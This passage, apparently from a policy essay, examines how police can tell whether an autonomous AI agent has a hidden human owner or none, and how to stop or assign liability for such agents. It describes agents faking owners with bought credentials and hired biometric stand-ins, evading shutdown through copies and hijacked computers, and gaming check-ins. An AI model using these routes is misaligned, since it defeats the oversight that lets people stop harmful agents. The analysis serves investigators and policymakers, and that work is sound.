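posterior odds = (1 ÷ 1,000) × 3 = 3 to 1,000

The chance that nobody is behind the agent rises from about 0.1% to about 0.3%. Investigators would need other evidence with a combined likelihood ratio of about 333 to reach even odds. All these numbers are assumptions. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the same year would give odds of 3 to 100.

A second year adds less evidence than the first, because a criminal who has already waited a year is more likely than most to wait another. If the probabilities for the second year are 0.95 and 0.8, the ratio for that year is about 1.2, and the odds after two years are about 3.6 to 1,000.

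Seeing a cash-out would be stronger evidence than not seeing one. On the same assumptions, the probability of a cash-out within a year is 0.1 for an ownerless agent and 0.7 for a human-run one, so seeing one would divide the odds that the agent is ownerless by seven.

### Imitation in both directions

A criminal has good reasons to make an agent look ownerless. Fagan explains that a creator could secretly program a supposedly unowned agent to work for them and pass on its income. The agent would look like an independent contractor to outsiders, which could help the creator avoid liability and tax. The disguise takes little effort, because the criminal mostly has to leave the money alone and let the agent pay its own bills.

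People have already passed off their own activity as that of independent agents. Moltbook, a forum meant only for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and became famous for posts in which agents founded a religion and declared humanity obsolete. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that an exposed database showed about 17,000 human accounts behind the site's claimed 1.5 million agents, and that a security flaw let people post as any agent. None of the six viral phenomena Li examined had started with a clearly autonomous account. The people involved mostly wanted attention or were promoting cryptocurrency, but a criminal could use the same pretence to avoid blame.

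An agent could also imitate a human owner to keep its accounts open. In a scenario that Hu and Fangting developed with the help of language models, an agent buys identity credentials, hires people to pass biometric checks for it and registers an invented person as its owner. The paperwork is in order, but nobody can arrange to meet the owner.

An ownerless agent would need more skill to appear to have an owner than a criminal would need to hide ownership by staying away from the agent's wallet. The models in AISI's tests still lacked some of that skill. For now, an agent with a hidden owner is much more likely than an ownerless agent that appears to have one.

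### Better tests

#### Who supplied the first money

Tracing the first deposit takes little work if it came straight from an exchange, because police need only the public blockchain and one legal demand. It can take months if the money went through a mixer or a foreign exchange that is slow to answer.

Whoever made the first deposit may no longer run the agent. Later deposits can be even less reliable evidence of who does, because anyone can send money to a wallet. Hu and Fangting note that a stranger could revive a bankrupt agent decades later by topping up its wallet, so one donation is weak evidence of ownership. If a deposit arrives every time the balance runs low, somebody is probably looking after the agent, although a program could make those payments too.

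#### Whether anyone can take the money or stop the agent

Control of a wallet is more informative than its funding, and sometimes anyone can check for that control for free by reading the wallet's program. TON's *Agentic wallet contracts*, a guide for developers on the TON blockchain, describes a wallet with two keys. The agent signs payments with one. The user holds the other and can use it to withdraw the money, replace the agent's key or deactivate the agent.

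If the user's key was used to sign a withdrawal last week, somebody is almost certainly in charge of the agent, unless another program has that key. If the key has never been used to sign anything, its owner may be waiting, may have died, or may have lost it.

When an agent's wallet has only one key, the agent's developer could still have kept a copy of it. The blockchain does not show how many copies exist, so investigators may wrongly conclude that only the agent can spend the money.

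Police also need to know who can log in to the hosting account, because that person can switch off the server without using the wallet. To find out, they need to make the usual legal demands. A copy of the disk will not help if the agent runs in sealed hardware.

#### Who reacts to a freeze

Police can also have an account frozen and see who responds. A person who wants the money might contact the stablecoin issuer, log in from home, or send new funds from another wallet.

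An outage at Moltbook provides some evidence of how people react when their agents stop working. In early February 2026, the site was offline for about 44 hours and reset every agent's login, so operators had to notice the problem and reconnect their agents. Li estimated from the timing of posts which agents were acting on people's prompts, since an agent on a timer posts at regular intervals and a person's prompts break the pattern. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

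This suggests that agents with attentive operators come back sooner. But Moltbook's agents had human operators, so the outage tested the operators' attentiveness and cannot show how an ownerless agent would behave.

The outage could also have exaggerated the difference. Li divides the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts by the average gap, and treats a result above 1 as a sign of human influence. Suppose an agent posts exactly every 4 hours, except that one of its 20 gaps lasts 44 hours. The average gap is 6 hours and the standard deviation is about 8.7, so the result is about 1.45. If the calculation includes the outage, a regular agent that resumed posting afterwards would seem to have a person prompting it, while one that never resumed would not.

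A freeze also has drawbacks, because it warns the suspect, ends a series of payments that police could have followed, and may harm an innocent customer. Investigators learn little if nobody responds, and not much more from a written complaint, since an agent can write one. It would be stronger evidence of a person if somebody came to an interview with bank records showing where the agent's first money came from.

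#### Whether hired people know their employer

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for physical tasks. In February 2026, an agent posted a job there to bring a cold Pepsi to "my human David" outside a club in Barcelona. Whoever took the job could have described David to the police. If the job had been to leave a parcel in a locker, the worker would have learned much less.

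Interviews like this take time, and a worker may warn the employer. Workers may also know very little. Krook imagines a terrorist attack that an agent divides into legal jobs, such as buying a backpack and renting storage space, so no worker knows the plan. A worker who has only exchanged messages with "Martin from Leeds" can't tell whether Martin is a criminal, an agent or an agent working for a criminal.

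Tracing where goods were delivered can help investigators. An agent that only needs to pay for computing has little use for a new phone or a case of wine, so a delivery of either suggests that a person is benefiting. However, the person who accepted the delivery might be another hired worker.

### Stopping an agent without finding its owner

Police may have to act before any of these tests gives a clear answer. They can still act because a hosting company can suspend a server, a model provider can revoke a key and a stablecoin issuer can freeze a wallet without knowing who owns them. Encryption does not prevent this. Fagan points out that the owner of a private server can turn it off or remove its drives even if nobody can read the agent's code.

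It is usually better to copy the server's disk first and then have all the companies act at once. If the host deletes the server before the disk is copied, police lose any prompts and keys on it. If the host acts before the issuer freezes the money, a copy of the agent on another server may move it.

Some agents would survive this. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in an agent's own wallet, and a copy that runs an open-weight model on a hijacked computer does not need a model provider or a paid host. Hu and Fangting expect that people will quarantine feral agents on blockchains rather than destroy them. Websites would stop listing the agents and stablecoin issuers would freeze the agents' tokens, but the agents' programs would remain on the blockchain.

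Cutting off an agent can also hurt the wrong person. If the agent is using a stolen cloud account, closing that account may shut down the victim's business.

### Who answers for an abandoned agent

A deployer who has stopped paying attention to an agent may still be liable for it. Wu writes that existing rules can assign responsibility to a company that deploys an agent, but that it is unresolved who is responsible when an anonymous developer uses decentralised infrastructure. Fagan suggests that courts could hold a creator strictly liable, so a victim would not have to prove intent or carelessness.

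Criminal liability is harder to establish. Krook argues that under current law, a user who asked for something legal would not be guilty of a crime the agent then committed. He proposes strict liability for risks that are common knowledge. People the agent hired would generally be innocent if they didn't know about the crime, but deliberately avoiding questions might not protect them.

According to Fagan, a hosting company is generally liable if it knowingly helps with illegal activity. If it kept the agent running after a police warning, it could therefore be liable, because the company would find it hard to claim ignorance.

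Victims may also want compensation when nobody can find a deployer. *The Agent Economy* suggests that agents could carry insurance or lock up cryptocurrency to pay for damage. Qu and colleagues would let authorities seize an agent's funds, while people who enable or benefit from its release would remain liable. An agent built for crime is unlikely to carry insurance, so seizing its funds seems more useful.

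Fagan also proposes rewards for anyone who captures or eliminates a malicious agent that nobody can locate. Rewards might attract skilled searchers, but they could also tempt someone to release an agent and then claim the reward for catching it.

### Identity checks for computing power and agent wallets

Arbel and colleagues want the law to connect every agent's actions to a person, much as banks must identify their customers. They propose that agents act through "algorithmic corporations", legal entities run by agents but owned by identifiable people. The corporation would hold the agent's money and computing power, and each of its actions would carry a digital certificate that a victim could use to find the corporation and then its owner. The owner could be liable for harm they could reasonably have prevented. They argue that the law would have to require this arrangement because too few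 people would adopt it voluntarily.

If the certificate system worked, investigators could replace months of tracing with one request. But it can work only where somebody refuses to deal with agents that have no certificate, as hosting companies and exchanges could. Wallets are harder to control because software can create one without a company. A rule for wallet companies would catch agents that use their services, but it would also give criminals a reason to avoid those companies.

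Hu and Fangting's invented standard shows how people might get around such a rule. The standard requires every agent to have a human owner and a named heir, who takes over when the owner dies. Attackers bribe witnesses to declare a living owner dead, or hide a death and keep the agent's income. The designers add more witnesses and stricter identity checks, but this makes a verified identity more valuable, which gives attackers more reason to fake one. An agent can also ignore the standard.

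The privacy objection is that a register connecting agents to their owners could also reveal what other people who use agents buy and read. Journalists and dissidents may have good reasons to stay out of the register, and criminals may steal the data. In May 2025, Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed support staff to copy customers' details, including images of identity documents. ITIF also raised privacy concerns about the American proposal for cloud customers.

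One possible compromise is a credential that proves its holder is a real person without revealing which one. This would make it harder for one operator to open thousands of accounts, but it would not give police a name. Alternatively, the issuer could keep holders' names and release them only under a court order. Police could then obtain a name, but this would require the kind of database that worries privacy critics.

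The case for identity checks is stronger for large amounts of rented computing power than for wallets, because customers have to get that computing power from a company and most people never need to rent so much. But a check at sign-up would not reveal that a customer had later died or lost interest. A hosting company could deal with many abandoned agents more simply by asking customers once a year whether they still want their servers and suspending those whose owners do not reply. A criminal would say yes, and a capable agent might learn to do the same, but someone who has forgotten about an agent is unlikely to have prepared it for the question.
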